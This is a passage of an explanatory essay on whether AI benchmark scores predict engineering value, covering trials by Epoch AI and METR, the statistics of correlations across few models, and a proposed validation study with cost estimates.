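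In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

A model can fail this test and still be useful. If a report takes a person ten hours to write and a model's draft takes four hours to correct, the draft saves six hours. But the draft may save no time if its mistakes are as hard to find as GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI's tests don't show which is true, because nobody timed the corrections.

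### Does a model with a higher score help more?

All the trials so far test whether AI helps by comparing work with AI to work without it. Someone choosing a model by its score needs to know whether higher-scoring models help more. The answers to these two questions can differ. For example, AI might save every team a day a week even if the choice between the five best models makes no difference. It might also slow a team down on average, with the strongest models doing the least harm.

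METR's later experiment had better models and a better result than its first, but the tools, pay, tasks and developers' experience with AI also changed. The two experiments therefore can't isolate the effect of higher benchmark scores. The interval around either result is also wide enough to leave the size of the improvement in doubt. Testing the effect of scores requires comparing several models over the same period on similar work.

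Few papers collect the data needed to test this. Caban cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation in which 83% measured technical performance and 30% included some human-centred evaluation, but only 15% did both. METR's maintainer study comes close, with a test score and an acceptance rate for each of five models. METR says that people can still use benchmarks to compare models. But it treated patches that failed the tests as rejected, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent, and acceptance is only a step towards value.

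Epoch AI's first round compared only six models, so it offers little more than a hint of a link between benchmark scores and engineering value. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models did best on. Open-weight models also tend to score lower on benchmarks.

### How much a correlation can show

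Suppose somebody does collect a benchmark score and a measure of value for each of n models and finds a correlation of r. To get a 95% interval, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its errors are roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with SE = 1/√(n − 3)

With ten models and r = 0.6, z is 0.693 and its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.378. The interval for z is 0.693 ± 0.741, or −0.048 to 1.434, which converts back to correlations from about −0.05 to 0.89. A correlation of 0.6 sounds like good evidence for the benchmark, but with ten models it is compatible with anything from no link to a very strong one.

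| Number of models | 95% interval when r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula assumes independent models and several of them usually come from the same family.

**Noisy measurements.** Noise in either measure makes a correlation look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between models that is real, so a reliability of 1 means no noise. On average,

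observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

A benchmark with many items might have a reliability of 0.9. An outcome such as hours saved is much noisier because tasks and engineers vary so much, so a reliability of 0.5 would be unsurprising. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54. Most of that drop comes from noise in measuring value, so the observed correlation would understate how well the benchmark predicts it. Doubling the number of tasks for each model would raise the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the expected correlation to 0.62.

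**Similar models.** Buyers mostly compare the best models, whose scores are close together. In October 2026 the five models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index had scores of 166, 166, 168, 169 and 169, according to Mantell and Stewart. If u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow group divided by that in a wider one, then

correlation in the narrow group = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

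The five scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5. If a wider group of models had a standard deviation of 6 (an invented figure), u would be 0.25, and a correlation of 0.8 in the wider group would fall to 0.2/√0.40 = 0.32 among the top five. The benchmark would be just as good, but differences of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that influences value. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are at opposite ends of this narrow range and roughly tied on Epoch AI's tasks.

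Adding old models to widen the range makes a correlation between scores and engineering value less informative. Models have improved at most things over the years, so almost any benchmark, even one about history, would correlate with engineering value across five generations of models. A benchmark should therefore predict that value better than the models' release dates do.

### A validation study

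A company that maintains payment software could test whether scores on a coding benchmark predict value for its own engineers in the following way.

1. **Write the claim.** For example: "Among models we could use, those with higher scores need fewer engineer hours per finished change." The company also decides which results would make it stop using the benchmark.
2. **Choose the outcome.** It counts the hours that engineers spend on prompting, checking, review and revision, plus repairs in the 90 days after the merge. Defects that reach customers get a separate count, because an average of hours could hide one disastrous failure.
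3. **Pick about 20 models.** They should come from several developers and have a wide range of scores. All of them run in the same harness, and the company records their benchmark scores before the study begins.
4. **Take tasks from the ordinary queue.** Engineers estimate how long each one would take, as in METR's trial, but can't choose which tasks to submit.
5. **Assign a model to each task at random.** Every engineer works with many models and doesn't know which is which, although some may guess from the style.
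6. **Check the measurements.** Logs or screen recordings supplement the engineers' own reports of their time. Two reviewers who don't know the model judge a sample of the finished changes. Caban proposes that agreement should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's α, a measure that corrects for chance, when a score will decide whether to deploy a system.
7. **Follow the changes for 90 days.** Somebody who doesn't know which model wrote the code traces each later bug to the change that caused it.
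8. **Compare scores with outcomes.** The company reports the correlation with its interval, the hours saved per ten points of score, and how well release date would have done instead.
9. **Predict new models.** It writes down a forecast for the next few models from their scores alone, and then tests them. A link that holds only for the original 20 is of little use to a buyer.

This study has no condition without AI, which avoids METR's worst problem. Engineers have less reason to hold back their favourite tasks if every task comes with a model, though they may still complain about the weak models. The study can't show whether AI helps at all, but a company that has already committed to AI may not need to know.

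The cost is the main obstacle. Suppose the true averages of the models differ with a standard deviation of 10% of the usual task time, while individual tasks vary by 70% even after allowing for the engineers' estimates. With k tasks per model,

reliability of outcome = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.70²/k)

A reliability of 0.5 requires 49 tasks per model, or 980 in all, somewhat more than METR needed for its second experiment. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the benchmark's reliability 0.9, the study would on average find a correlation of 0.54, with an interval of about 0.12 to 0.79. That would be enough to detect a link but not to tell how strong it is. A reliability of 0.8 requires 3,920 tasks, which at two hours each and METR's original $150 an hour would cost nearly $1.2 million in engineers' time, though the company would also get the finished work.

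A cheaper version could give every model the same 50 old tasks and time how long engineers take to bring each result up to standard. METR suggests a similar comparison of how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch. Using the same tasks for every model removes a lot of noise. But an engineer who has already corrected one solution to a task will correct the next one faster, so each solution to a task should go to a different engineer, or engineers should correct the solutions in random order.

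### Is it enough to rank the models?

A defender of benchmarks could reply that a buyer only has to pick the better of two models, which doesn't require knowing how many hours a point is worth.

The reply is partly right. If score and value both follow bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of ρ, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also the more valuable with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

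For ρ = 0.8 this is 80%, which is useful given how little effort it takes to read a leaderboard. For ρ = 0.32, the correlation among the top five in the earlier example, it is about 60%, not much better than chance. So the ranking is most reliable for choices that few buyers find difficult, such as between a leading model and one from two years ago. Estimating ρ also requires a validation study or something like it.

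Rankings also leave out price, so even a perfect ranking by usefulness can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose the more useful model saves each of a team's 20 engineers an extra half hour a week. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $1,000. If the model costs $1,500 a week more to run, the team should choose the other one.

### Why not run your own trial?

An engineering manager might skip the benchmarks and test models on the team's own work. Chandra says that large companies use benchmarks for early decisions but always run an A/B test before a launch, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With thousands of users, such a test can detect small differences quickly.

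A small team can find out from a trial that a model is badly suited to its work, but not which of two good models is better. If individual tasks vary by 70%, as before, measuring the difference between two models to within 10 percentage points takes about 380 tasks with each. A team that finishes 20 tasks a week would need 38 weeks to test both, and by then both would probably be out of date. Measuring the difference to within 30 points takes about 42 tasks with each model, or a month.

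The team could also follow Epoch AI's suggestion to choose tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically check how well AI does them. Ten or so tasks with written criteria take a few days to prepare, and no control group has to work without AI. The results can show when a particular task is ready to hand over to AI, though they don't measure the hours saved. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its own set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.
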